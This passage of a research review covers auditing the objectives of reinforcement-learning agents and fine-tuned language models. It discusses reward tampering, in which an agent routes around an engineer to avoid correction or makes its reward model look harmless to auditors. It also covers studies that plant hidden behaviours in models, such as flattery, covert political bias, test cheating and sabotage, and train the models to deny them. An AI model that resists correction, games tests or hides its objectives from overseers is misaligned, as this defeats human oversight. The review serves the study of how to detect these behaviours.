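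One way to use an uncertain world model safely is to change the agent's behaviour only if the change is an improvement under every model that fits the data. Delgrange reports that this works in small settings with fixed data, but that it needs a lot of data and doesn't extend to general problems.

Delgrange proposes that in unanticipated situations, a language model should revise the specification and write a small program as a new world model. The verifier then checks this program. If a corridor is blocked, for example, the language model would rewrite the part of the specification that assumed it was open. Delgrange acknowledges that the generated programs may be inconsistent and that gradual drift in the specification could amplify errors. The verifier can show that a program satisfies the revised specification, but an auditor would also have to check that the revision still matches what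 the warehouse's owners wanted.

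## Does changing the reward model change the agent's behaviour?

The most direct way to find out whether a reward model governs an agent is to edit the model and see whether the agent's choices change. Psychologists use a similar test on animals. They train a rat to perform an action for food, let it eat its fill so the food is less appealing, and then check whether it still performs the action. *A Unified Theoretical Framework for Cognitive Sequencing* reports that moderately trained rats adjust easily, while overtrained rats keep performing the action as before.

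Psychologists call behaviour goal-directed in the rats that adjust and habitual in the rats that carry on. According to the review *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, an action is goal-directed if it reflects knowledge of its consequences and the animal wants those consequences when it chooses. Daw, Niv and Dayan gave a computational account of the difference in 2005. As *Modeling effects of intrinsic and extrinsic rewards* describes it, a "tree" system builds a model of the task and searches it for the best sequence of steps, while a "cache" stores which action brings the most reward in each situation but not where the action leads. The cache needs less computation but adapts less well to change. A planner with a world model resembles the tree, and a value function or trained policy resembles the cache.

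The evidence from people is less clear. *Model-based learning protects against forming habits* (Gillan, Otto and colleagues, 2015) links model-based learning to sensitivity to devaluation, but *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five failed attempts to induce habits experimentally. The latter paper also describes experimenters simply telling participants that an outcome is no longer desirable, which is the closest human equivalent of editing a reward model.

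*Hierarchical Action Control* points out that extensively trained animals ignore devaluation only in tests where the experimenters withhold the food. An animal that receives the devalued food can learn from it. Similarly, an agent that keeps training after an edit to its reward model may learn new behaviour from the new rewards, so the auditor should freeze every other component.

Unlike psychologists, auditors can also copy their subject exactly. In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, Schulz and Scheuber (2026) recommend comparing a changed machine with an identical, unchanged copy over repeated runs. They also distinguish a machine's abilities from its dispositions, meaning what it does while its abilities are intact. If the cleaning robot stops scrubbing after an edit, the auditor should check whether it still can, because the edit may have damaged a skill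 instead of changing a preference.

### What an edit should do in each design

When an engineer set the reward for scrubbing the kitchen to 0, the robot left for the living room at its next decision. The robot simulates two steps ahead, and this edit changed rewards within those steps. An edit that changes only later rewards may have no effect on the robot's behaviour.

Suppose the owner is about to start cooking, and the engineer adds a penalty for getting in the cook's way. If the robot scrubs for two more steps (plan A), it will be in the way whatever it does next, so the state at the end of plan A is now worth −2 instead of 2. Plan A should score

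$$1 + 0.9 \times 1 + 0.81 \times (-2) = 0.28$$

This is far below the 2.43 for driving to the living room (plan B). But the value function learned its rating of 2 from the old rewards. Until somebody retrains it, plan A still scores 3.52 and the robot stays in the kitchen. The rating would have to fall below about 0.65 before the robot switched to plan B.

An agent that plans on reward alone, like PETS, has no outdated rating to correct. Suppose the whole penalty of 2 comes at the third step, when a robot in the living room would earn 1 for cleaning. With a three-step horizon, plan A scores 0.28 and plan B scores 0.81, so the robot leaves at its next decision. With a two-step horizon, plan A scores 1.9 and plan B scores 0, so the robot stays. Retraining its world model wouldn't help, because the planner never reaches the third step.

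Editing TD-MPC2's reward model would change its behaviour immediately if the edit affected the three steps it simulates, but its value function would need retraining to account for changes to later rewards. DreamerV3's behaviour wouldn't change until someone retrained its policy. MuZero's reward predictions are harder to edit separately because one network predicts both the reward and the next state. Even if an engineer changed only the reward predictions, the search would still use a value function and policy trained on the old ones.

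An auditor can use these differences to find out where a preference comes from. If the robot avoids a penalty one step away but ignores the same penalty ten steps away, its reward model probably determines its choice in the first case and its value function in the second.

### Giving people something to edit

Developers can easily add the cook's penalty if the reward model is code, but a learned reward model has no line of code where they could add it. Tamassia, De Smet and Marra (2026), in *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models*, say that developers can't replace Dreamer's reward predictor without further training, because people can't write a new rule in terms of its unlabelled inputs.

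Their alternative adds a layer of named properties between the internal state and the reward:

$$p(r \mid z) = \sum_s p(r \mid s)\, p(s \mid z)$$

Here $z$ is the agent's internal state and $s$ is a set of properties that people have chosen, such as the agent's coordinates on a grid. A network learns $p(s \mid z)$, the probability of each set of properties given that state, and people write $p(r \mid s)$, the rule that turns properties into reward. An engineer can move the goal by changing its two coordinates in this rule. If the network gives a 90% probability that the agent is in the goal's column and an independent 80% probability that it is in the goal's row, the predicted chance of a reward is 72%.

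After the edit, the agent can immediately use tree search to plan with the new rule. Developers can also retrain its policy and value function on imagined events, which takes computation but no new experience in the environment. Tamassia and colleagues report that their agents adapted to new tasks much better than purely neural ones.

The method works only if the new rule uses properties that the network already tracks and labels correctly. If nobody supplies correct labels in training, the network can give a property any meaning that predicts the old rewards. Suppose it uses the label "living room" for both the living room and the hallway. This would do no harm while the robot earned rewards only in the kitchen. But if an engineer rewarded it for being in the living room, it might go to the hallway. Such an error can stay hidden until someone edits the rule, which is another reason for an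 auditor to try several edits.

### Testing agents with a local change

The Local Change Adaptation (LoCA) experiments adapt the devaluation test to artificial agents. The original version, in *The LoCA Regret* (van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020), uses tasks with two end points, T1 and T2, on opposite sides of the environment. The experiment has three phases.

1. The agent trains with a reward of 4 for reaching T1 and 2 for reaching T2, so from most places it learns to go to T1.
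2. The reward for T1 drops to 1. The agent now starts every episode close to T1, in a zone it can't leave, so it experiences the new reward but nothing else.
3. The agent can train anywhere again, and the researchers regularly test it from starting points roughly midway between T1 and T2.

An agent that makes full use of its world model should go to T2 from the very first test, even though it has had no chance to practise this since the change. Van Seijen and colleagues measure how far an agent falls short of this ideal:

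$$\text{LoCA regret} = \sum_i (1 - f_i)\,\Delta$$

$f_i$ is the share of episodes in test $i$ in which the agent reaches T2 in time, and $\Delta$ is the number of training steps between tests. A regret of 0 means the agent changed its behaviour everywhere as soon as it had learned about T1.

They compared agents against Sarsa, a standard method that learns the value of actions without a world model. The tasks were a small grid and a version of mountain car with T1 at the top of the hill and T2 at the bottom.

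| Task | Agent | Regret when learning the new task from scratch | LoCA regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Sarsa | 30,090 | 14,920 |
| Grid | World model with full planning | 7,290 | 0 |
| Grid | World model with one value update per step | 10,250 | 1,720 |
| Mountain car | Sarsa | 12,550 | 7,300 |
| Mountain car | MuZero, at its best setting for LoCA | 15,210 | 2,240 |

With full planning, the LoCA regret stayed at 0 even when the researchers slowed the agent's learning tenfold. MuZero did much better than Sarsa but still fell well short of the ideal, even though the task was far simpler than the games it is known for. Doubling the search to 100 simulations per step made no substantial difference.

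Van Seijen and colleagues found a possible explanation in another test on the grid. They gave agents world models that predicted several steps at once, on the assumption that the agent would keep behaving as usual. Predicting five steps at a time instead of one lowered the regret on a new task from 42,980 to 34,510, but raised the LoCA regret from 1,680 to 34,770. The model's predictions depended on the old behaviour, so they were wrong once a different behaviour became best. Developers who judge agents only by how fast they learn a single task could therefore choose a design that responds badly to edits.

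The experiment says less about PlaNet, Dreamer's predecessor, which couldn't solve this mountain car task even before the change.

### PlaNet and DreamerV2

In *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) simplified the test. They froze the agent at intervals during the second phase and measured its return from starting points across the environment. They classified the agent as adaptive only if its return was close to the best possible.

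On a grid, three agents with world models learned the original task about equally well, but only one adapted when the reward at end point T1 was reduced to 1. It updated its values for randomly chosen states, including ones far from T1. The other two mostly moved back and forth, reaching neither end point and usually earning nothing, while Sarsa kept going to T1 and earned the reduced reward. An agent that only partly adapts to a changed reward model can therefore behave in a way that isn't optimal under either the old or the new one, and comparing the two models wouldn't help an auditor predict that behaviour.

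Wan and colleagues then tested PlaNet and DreamerV2 on a simulated two-jointed arm that had to reach one of two targets and stay there. Both agents learn from recordings of their experience. When the reward changed, the researchers kept the recordings in one version of the test, and in the other they deleted them and started again with 50 episodes of random movement. Both agents learned the original task, but neither adapted to the new reward in either version.

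The agents' predicted rewards show why they failed. With the old recordings in place, the reward model learned from a mixture of old and new rewards and overestimated the reward for T1. Without them, it learned the new reward for T1 but forgot the rewards everywhere else. PlaNet plans on reward alone and has no value function that could have preserved the old preference, but it still failed because its reward model was wrong.

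Wan and colleagues identify four causes of failure. Their agents had to learn the new reward from experience, whereas an auditor would edit the reward model directly. A direct edit avoids some of these causes but not others.

| Cause of failure | Does directly editing a programmed reward avoid it? |
|---|---|
| The agent updates values only for the states it visits | No, values elsewhere still reflect the old reward |
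| The world model's predictions assume the old behaviour | No |
| Old recordings interfere with learning the new reward | Yes |
| Without old recordings, the network forgets other rewards | Yes |

Wan and colleagues think outdated values partly explain MuZero's result. When MuZero searches, it stores an improved estimate of the current state's value, and it later trains its value function on the stored estimates. In the second phase, it generates new estimates only near T1. The estimates for the rest of the environment are still based on T1 being worth 4, so training on them reinforces the old values. Someone who edited MuZero's predicted rewards directly would face the same problem.

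A successful edit to a learned reward model may not last. If an engineer fine-tuned the model to give T1 a reward of 1 and ordinary training then resumed on recordings that still contain the old reward of 4, the prediction would drift back up. The engineer would have to correct the stored rewards as well.

### Forgetting only what has changed

Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, fixed both problems with the recordings. Agents usually discard their oldest recordings when the store is full. In the new method, once an agent has enough recordings from near its current state, it discards the oldest of those. New recordings from near T1 therefore replace old ones from the same area, while recordings from the rest of the environment stay.

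The method identifies nearby states using a network trained on random movements to give similar encodings to states one action apart. For PlaNet and DreamerV2, which learn from sequences, the method keeps the recorded movements but blanks out the old rewards.

With this modification, both agents came close to the best possible return after the reward changed. DreamerV2's predicted rewards confirm the explanation. With a large ordinary store, it predicted a reward of about 2.5 for T1, whose true reward was 1. That prediction was higher than the 2 for T2, so T1 still looked better. With a small ordinary store, it predicted T1 correctly but forgot T2. With local forgetting, it predicted T1 correctly and still remembered the rest.

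In a further experiment on a small grid, two agents with large ordinary stores came close to the best return soon after the change, while their stores held a useful mixture of old and new recordings. As training continued, the old recordings disappeared and performance declined. An auditor who tested the agents only once, early on, could have concluded that the change had worked.

Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues tested only reward changes, in environments that were easy to explore. Reaching a target in the simpler arm task took about 25 actions on average, and they warn that longer tasks may also require better planning. *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) tests another remedy on PlaNet and Dreamer in the same arm task.

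### Do model-based agents adapt quickly?

The grid agent with full planning adapted as quickly as Leike and colleagues had predicted for agents with world models. The deep-learning agents show that having a world model doesn't guarantee fast adaptation. The world model must be accurate well beyond the agent's usual routes, and the planner must carry the new reward back to every state where it matters.

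There appear to be no published LoCA results for agents from 2025 or 2026, such as Dreamer 4, though some may exist. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) still relies on the earlier experiments to conclude that learning a model and searching with it don't by themselves ensure that an agent revises outdated predictions while keeping valid ones. Newer agents may do better, but an auditor would have to test that.

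A policy can forget a task while the reward model stays intact. The agents in *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets* (2026) learned a series of tasks and kept training on recordings of the old ones. In all three runs, the policy forgot an old task, but the reward predictor kept 99% to 106% of its original ability to distinguish success from failure on it. The critic's average rating of old-task states rose from 0.84 to 0.91. An auditor who inspected either the reward predictor or the critic would have wrongly expected the agent to perform the old task.

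*Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise found that a world model had no obvious benefit when tasks changed, except that the agent needed less experience. The paper suggests that the world model's knowledge may apply to every task, while the policy remains specific to one.

Retraining can be fairly quick when the change is to an agent's physics. In *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026), a small robot car needed about 10,000 steps to adjust to a change in how it handled, and about 40,000 to move from simulation to the real world. The study leaves changes to the reward function for future work.

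### Would a capable agent accept the edit?

The agents discussed so far could not interfere with the edit. A more capable agent might be able to avoid the engineer, alter the new reward function or install its own. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) examine which designs would give an agent a reason to do so. They define reward tampering as an agent inappropriately influencing the process that determines its reward. They say current agents mostly lack the ability to tamper seriously.

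Let $S_t$ be the state at step $t$ and $\Theta_t$ the settings of the reward function installed at that step. A standard agent choosing at step $k$ tries to maximise the rewards it will receive:

$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\, \Theta_t)$$

It can raise this total by changing the future settings $\Theta_t$, for example to ones that give the highest reward whatever happens. A safer agent scores all future states with its current settings:

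$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\, \Theta_k)$$

In this design, installing a more generous reward function no longer raises the score, so Leike and colleagues saw no incentive for the agent to tamper with the reward function. Everitt and colleagues show that such an agent may still have an incentive to keep its current reward function, because a new one would change what it does later.

Suppose the cleaning robot can earn a reward of 10 by cleaning the kitchen, but the direct route passes an engineer who will edit its reward model so that the robot leaves the kitchen alone. A detour around the engineer leaves two fewer steps for cleaning, so the robot would earn 8. If it expects the edit to change its later actions, it predicts that passing the engineer will earn 0 by its current reward function. It therefore takes the detour and avoids the correction.

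The robot would accept the edit if it planned as though it would follow its current reward function forever. It would expect to earn 10 on the direct route and 8 on the detour, so it would go past the engineer. After the edit, it would plan with the new reward function. Everitt and colleagues call this design TI-ignoring because the agent ignores its time inconsistency (the fact that its future choices may conflict with its present plan). They call the robot that takes the detour TI-considering.

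The comparison uses a grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks and penalises diamonds. Visiting the user corrects the reward function, and the agent can also change its settings directly.

| Design | What the best-performing agent does |
|---|---|
| Standard | Changes the settings to reward both, then collects rocks and diamonds |
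| Current reward function, TI-considering | Avoids the user and the settings, and collects rocks |
| Current reward function, TI-ignoring | Neither avoids the user nor changes the settings, and collects diamonds |

The TI-considering agent could pass most tests of its reward model. An auditor could find the model, understand it and correctly predict that the agent would collect rocks. But the objective would be wrong, and the agent would have a reason to prevent anyone from correcting it.

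Planners such as PETS resemble the TI-ignoring design within their horizon, because they choose a whole sequence of actions using the current reward function, as though nothing would change before the sequence ended. A learned value function complicates this, because it may reflect what happened after earlier edits. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that some variants of Sarsa may be naturally TI-considering, while Q-learning may be naturally TI-ignoring. Q-learning learns the value of the best available action even if the agent does something else. Two agents with the same reward model could therefore respond differently to the same engineer if they learned their value functions differently.

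### What it costs to accept correction

A TI-ignoring agent doesn't plan for the possibility that its objective will change. It may spend hours moving rocks into the goal area and, after an edit to its reward function, hours moving them out again. It may also be less careful about side effects that a later objective would penalise. It has no incentive to protect its reward function from accidental damage or an intruder. Everitt and colleagues say the choice of design depends on whether protecting the reward function from accidents matters more than letting the user change it.

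Everitt and colleagues also consider agents that treat the user's instructions as evidence about an unknown intended reward. Such an agent can plan for several possible objectives and has a reason to consult the user. But it may ignore a correction that it judges uninformative, and it may misjudge what the user wants if its designers gave it the wrong assumptions about how instructions relate to wishes. Its incentive to learn more could even lead it to interrogate the user forcefully. An engineer can't count on changing this agent's behaviour by replacing its reward function, because the agent treats the correction as one more piece of evidence. As a compromise, Everitt and colleagues suggest making the agent TI-ignoring about changes to the learning process, so that people can switch the learning off if it goes wrong.

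An agent can also tamper with the input to its reward function without changing the function, as the robot does when it covers its dirt sensor. Developers can address this by scoring the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its sensor readings, since a robot that has covered its sensor can still believe that the floor is dirty. However, the reward function must then interpret those beliefs correctly. Suppose the world model represents 90% confidence that the floor is clean as (0.9, 0.1), and retraining reverses the order of the two numbers. The unchanged reward function would then reward the agent for believing that the floor is dirty. An auditor should therefore repeat the tests after developers retrain the world model, even if the reward model has not changed.

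The proof that a TI-ignoring agent has no reason to influence its reward function assumes that the function is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. An audit can break this assumption. If the auditor reads the reward model and switches off robots whose objectives look dangerous, the reward model also affects the robot through the auditor's decision. A sufficiently capable robot whose objective required it to keep cleaning would then have a reason to make its reward model look harmless.

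## Is a fine-tuned language model's objective harder to audit?

Chatbot developers also train explicit reward models, so a chatbot resembles a planning agent more during training than afterwards. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of replies, a reward model learns to predict which reply they prefer, and the language model learns to write replies that the reward model scores highly. After training, the chatbot normally runs without the reward model, much like DreamerV3, which learned from predicted rewards but acts on its policy alone.

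### From the reward model to the weights

Developers usually build the reward model from an existing language model by adding a final layer that outputs a single number, as Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* For a prompt $x$, a preferred reply $y^+$ and a rejected reply $y^-$, training reduces

$$-\ln \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

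The function $\sigma$ turns a difference in reward into the probability that a person prefers the first reply. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

The next stage adjusts the language model $\pi$. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, write the quantity that training maximises in roughly this form:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big]$$

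The second term penalises the model for moving away from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy from before this stage, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. Dreamer 4's training includes a similar term. If training reached the exact optimum, the probability of each reply would be

$$\pi(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

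Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a bad business plan, and the model has only two possible replies. The frozen copy flatters the user 90% of the time and is frank 10%. The reward is 1 for the frank reply and 0 for the flattering one. The fine-tuned model is frank 45% of the time with $\beta = 0.5$ and 86% of the time with $\beta = 0.25$. An auditor who read the reward model correctly would still mispredict the usual reply at $\beta = 0.5$, because the fine-tuned model's effective objective includes a preference for what the frozen copy would have written.

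The same formula suggests a way to get the reward back out of the weights. Rearranging it gives

$$\beta \ln \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} = r(x,y) - \beta \ln Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for every reply to a given prompt, so it cancels when an auditor compares two replies. In the example, the auditor could recover the reward difference of 1 from the two models' probabilities. Real training does not reach the optimum, so the ratio is only a rough guide to the reward developers used.

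### A language model as its own reward model

Razin and colleagues call the left-hand side of that equation an implicit reward model. Every fine-tuned language model has one, and some developers train it directly. They use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model and adjusts the language model until the ratio is higher for the replies that people preferred.

Earlier studies had found that implicit reward models often rank unfamiliar replies less accurately than explicit ones, even with the same starting model and training data. One proposed explanation was that an implicit reward model has to learn to write good replies as well as recognise them. Razin and colleagues tested this on the task of finding a route that visits every point of a network once and returns to the start. Their implicit models identified the correct route in 99.3% of new test pairs, slightly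 more than the explicit models' 98.0%. They did this without ever writing a correct route themselves, so learning to recognise correct routes evidently didn't depend on learning to write them.

The proposed explanation is that an implicit reward model is more sensitive to wording than an explicit one. When training raises an explicit model's reward for one reply, the rewards for other replies change according to how similar their internal representations are to that reply's, and these representations tend to capture meaning. An implicit model's reward also depends on the particular words. For example, raising the probability that an answer begins with "Yes" lowers the probability of other openings, including "Absolutely", which means the same thing.

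In one experiment, researchers trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer four expressions of agreement over four of disagreement, then paraphrased all eight. The explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit models were right about 2% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing.

The results were less extreme with ordinary chat data and six language models of up to 8 billion parameters:

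| Replies used in the test | Accuracy of explicit reward models | Accuracy of implicit reward models |
|---|---|---|
| New replies of the kind used in training | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Paraphrased or translated replies | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Replies about mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

Implicit reward models did better on the unfamiliar subjects, so an auditor can't assume that explicit ones always generalise better. But an auditor who uses a language model's own probabilities to measure its preferences should repeat the measurement with several paraphrases of the replies, because a preference that reverses when the replies are reworded is about wording.

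These accuracies measure how often a reward model gives the higher score to the reply labeled as better in the test data. They don't measure how well either kind of reward model predicts what a language model will do after training on it. An auditor may therefore have an explicit reward model that ranks replies accurately, but a chatbot that learned something else from it.

### Keeping the reward model when the model acts

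Some systems do keep the reward model at run time. In best-of-$n$ selection, the language model writes $n$ replies, the reward model scores each one, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. If an engineer edits the reward model, the next choice can change without retraining, as it did when the cleaning robot left the kitchen. Best-of-$n$ selection is close to planning one step ahead, except that it needs no world model if the reward model scores the reply itself rather than its consequences.

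The language model still determines which replies are available. A reply that it would write 1% of the time has a 15% chance of appearing among 16 samples and a 99% chance among 500. A larger sample gives the reward model more influence, but also more chances to pick a reply that it overrates. An auditor who wants to predict the output has to examine both models.

The same distinction between training and run time applies when people write the reward by hand. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *A Roadmap for Human-Agent Moral Alignment*, object that RLHF and DPO leave values implicit, because developers deduce them from people's preferences between outputs. As an alternative, they discuss fine-tuning with reward functions that researchers write to encode moral values. Such rewards are transparent and take few resources to apply, but they are simple, inflexible and unable to adapt to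 different users. Tennant and colleagues recommend combining handwritten rewards with learned reward models.

However, a readable rule doesn't automatically make the objective of the model trained on it readable. Suppose a rule subtracts 3 points whenever a language model breaks a promise in a trading game. Anyone can read that rule, but after fine-tuning the model acts on its weights. It may have learned to keep promises in general or only in trading games, since both habits avoid the penalty in training. Turner's argument that a trained policy doesn't necessarily pursue reward applies equally to readable and unreadable rewards. Developers could keep enforcing the rule by also using it to reject replies at run time.

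### Searching for a planted objective

Researchers have tested how well people can audit a language model by training models with hidden objectives and asking auditors who don't know the objectives to find them. Marks and colleagues ran such an auditing game in 2025. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), their model had learned to exploit a series of fictional biases in reward models and had been trained not to admit it. Because the biases were invented, an outside reviewer couldn't recognise them from the outputs alone. Three of the four teams found the objective.

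That result shows that an audit can succeed without a reward model to inspect, but four teams are too few to give a reliable success rate. The game also can't be repeated with the same people once they know the answer. In 2025, *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described an automated investigator that uncovered the hidden goal in a challenge its developers had earlier given to human teams. The investigator could chat with the model, analyse data and use interpretability tools.

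In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used automated investigators to make a much larger comparison. They trained 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations. Others, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, appear only in particular contexts.

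The researchers planted each behaviour by training some models on conversations that demonstrated it and others on 40,000 documents describing fictional tests in which a model had displayed it. They then trained each model not to reveal the behaviour, using either a milder method that only showed it evasive answers or a stricter one that also penalised answers that revealed the behaviour. Fourteen behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of hiding them give the 56 models.

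The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a relatively small language model. After a limited investigation, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another language model counted the audit as a success if any guess described that behaviour. The researchers ran the audit 16 times on each model with each set of tools.

| What the investigator could use besides ordinary chat | Audits that succeeded |
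|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Steering the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Reports from Petri, another automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Many replies whose opening words a helper had supplied | 51.6% |
| Many messages that the model wrote in the user's place | 53.2% |
| Many continuations of plain text, without the chat format | 58.0% |

The last three tools worked because a helper model wrote many varied inputs for them. When the investigator had to write its own inputs for the same techniques, it did no better than with chat alone. It often didn't try them, and it never used text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it.

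Success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Across all the tools, investigators succeeded in an average of 51.3% of audits of models trained on documents with the milder concealment, and 22.2% of audits of models trained on conversations with the stricter concealment. For the latter group, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points over ordinary chat.

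Sheshadri and colleagues expect that better use of the tools could improve these percentages, and a more capable investigator might need less help. However, the researchers planted each behaviour by narrow fine-tuning, which may leave clearer traces than the broad training that gives an ordinary chatbot its values. Allowing ten guesses is also generous, because an auditor with ten possible objectives would still have to find out which one was real.

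Giving these auditors a reward model would not have helped, because the behaviours came from demonstrations and documents rather than RLHF. Ordinary chatbots also learn from human writing and example conversations before a reward model scores their replies, so an auditor who fully understood the reward model could still miss preferences learned in those earlier stages.

### Questions, answers and internal activity

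Language models have one large advantage for an auditor. They can answer questions about themselves, whereas a robot that has learned to drift towards its charger can't report that it does so. Sheshadri and colleagues report in a summary of their work that, before models were trained not to disclose their hidden behaviour, those that had learned it from conversations described it on about 9% of test prompts, and those that had learned it from documents did so on about 51%. The 9% is striking because those models had seen only examples of the behaviour and no description of it.

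But after the stricter training against disclosure, the rates fell to about 1% and 2%, while the behaviours remained. Developers can evidently change a language model's statements about its objective without changing the objective. A denial is therefore weak evidence that there is nothing to find, though an admission still gives an auditor something to test.

An auditor can also discover what a model learned without asking it directly. Some AuditBench models give only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic and behave normally with everyone else, so an auditor who never mentions Anthropic sees nothing unusual. When the investigator had these models write the user's messages, they produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The investigator then found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

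If a planning agent has a world model that can generate typical scenes, an auditor could look through those scenes for anything that never varies. This could have helped with the CoinRun agent, whose auditors had to think of moving the coin themselves. Nobody appears to have tested this as an auditing method.

Interpretability tools can also help an investigator decide where to look. A sparse autoencoder separates a network's internal activity into features that people can often label. When the investigator examined a model with a hidden bias against AI regulation, the autoencoder highlighted features related to AI governance, and the investigator's success rose from 1 of 16 runs to 8. The investigator succeeded in 14 runs with an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's internal activity in words, and in 15 runs with each of two methods that only collect text.

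Across all the models, the five interpretability tools helped less. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for models trained on documents with the milder concealment. They slightly lowered it for models with the stricter concealment, sometimes because the investigator followed false leads from the tools.

Correct evidence can also fail to lead to the right conclusion. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the answers the tests expected. The sparse autoencoder found features about competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. Saliency maps of reward models have the same weakness.

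An audit can be more reliable when models aren't trained to hide anything. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had a person work with an automated auditing agent to examine five models. The person and agent identified all three that had learned to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. However, the sample is small and provides little evidence about whether an audit would catch a saboteur that conceals what it is doing.

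### Reconstructing a reward from behaviour

An auditor can also try to infer a reward that would explain a language model's replies. Bou and colleagues tested this on models whose training reward they knew. They used RLHF to make several small language models less toxic, with a toxicity classifier in place of human judges. For each prompt, they collected a reply $y^+$ from the detoxified model and a reply $y^-$ from the original.

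Their method converts each reply into a list of numbers $\phi(y)$ and looks for weights $\theta$ that explain why the detoxified model's replies differ from the original's:

$$P(y^+ \text{ preferred to } y^-) = \sigma\big(\alpha\,\theta^\top[\phi(y^+) - \phi(y^-)]\big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is a fixed scale. Many weights can fit the same replies. Suppose every detoxified reply has one fewer swear word and one fewer exclamation mark than its partner. A reward that subtracts 2 for each swear word predicts the same preferences between these replies as one that subtracts 1 for each swear word and 1 for each exclamation mark. But only the second reward penalizes an enthusiastic reply that has exclamation marks and no swearing.

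Bou and colleagues therefore estimated a probability distribution over the weights instead of choosing one answer. They divided the data into five rounds and used the distribution from each round as the starting point for the next. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the resulting reward picked the detoxified reply in 77% of pairs. In a second task, on helpfulness, the figure was 73%.

They then retrained the original 1-billion-parameter model with the average reward. With the estimate from the first round, the model learned to avoid toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And". With later estimates, it wrote fluent replies and its toxicity fell about as much as it had under the true reward. These retraining results are better evidence than the accuracy figures, because an estimate from a single pass over the data had slightly higher accuracy than one from five rounds but left far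 more uncertainty about the weights.

An auditor could use the uncertainty, measured by the spread of possible rewards, to find replies for which the reconstructed reward is probably wrong. When the researchers added irrelevant marker words to some prompts, this spread distinguished marked from unmarked cases with a score of 0.86 to 0.88, where 0.5 is chance. With an ordinary toxicity score, the result was 0.55 to 0.58.

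Even a narrow distribution can be wrong, because the method assumes that reward is a weighted sum of fixed features. If that assumption is false, more data will still narrow the estimate. Bou and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption restricts the method to fairly simple behaviour, and that weak features can hide what matters. They studied replies of about 20 tokens (words or parts of words), and the auditors already knew that the training concerned toxicity or helpfulness. Finding an unsuspected loyalty in long conversations would be much harder.

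Even so, a reconstruction starts from what the fine-tuned model learned, which an auditor can't discover by inspecting the original reward model. An auditor who has both the reconstruction and the original could compare them to estimate what Leike and colleagues call the reward-result gap.

### What behaviour leaves undecided

This approach has limits even with unlimited observations. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) consider an agent that always chooses what its internal world model predicts is best. They generously assume that the auditor knows the agent's goal and that the agent's beliefs about the effects of its actions are correct in the environment where the auditor watches it.

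In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments. The auditor wants to know which one the AI will choose for patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a particular level. In the data, 40% of patients already had that blood pressure. For those patients, treatment 1 always worked and treatment 0 worked half the time.

Two different world models fit all the data, even though it seems to favour treatment 1. The models differ on what would happen if the drug gave every patient that blood pressure. In one, treatment 1 would work for 80% of patients and treatment 0 for 20%. In the other, treatment 1 would work for 40% and treatment 0 for 80%. The patients who already had that blood pressure may differ in other ways from those who need a drug to reach it, so the data can't show which model the AI has learned.

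The observations do narrow the possibilities. Let $\Delta$ be the success rate that the AI expects from treatment 1 minus the rate it expects from treatment 0. Without data, $\Delta$ could be anything from −1 to 1. With the data, it must lie between −0.4 and 0.8. In this example the width of the range is

$$2(1-q)$$

where $q$ is the share of observed patients who already had the relevant blood pressure. If 95% had it, the range would be only 0.1 wide, and the auditor could often rule out one treatment. The prediction is least certain for the situations that the auditor has rarely seen.

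Uncertainty about the AI's goal widens the range again. If the AI pursues its own idea of health, and at least 90% of truly healthy patients count as healthy under it, the range becomes −0.64 to 0.82. If the auditor knows nothing about how the AI's goal relates to health, the range returns to −1 to 1 and the observations don't help. An auditor looking for a hidden objective starts in roughly that position.

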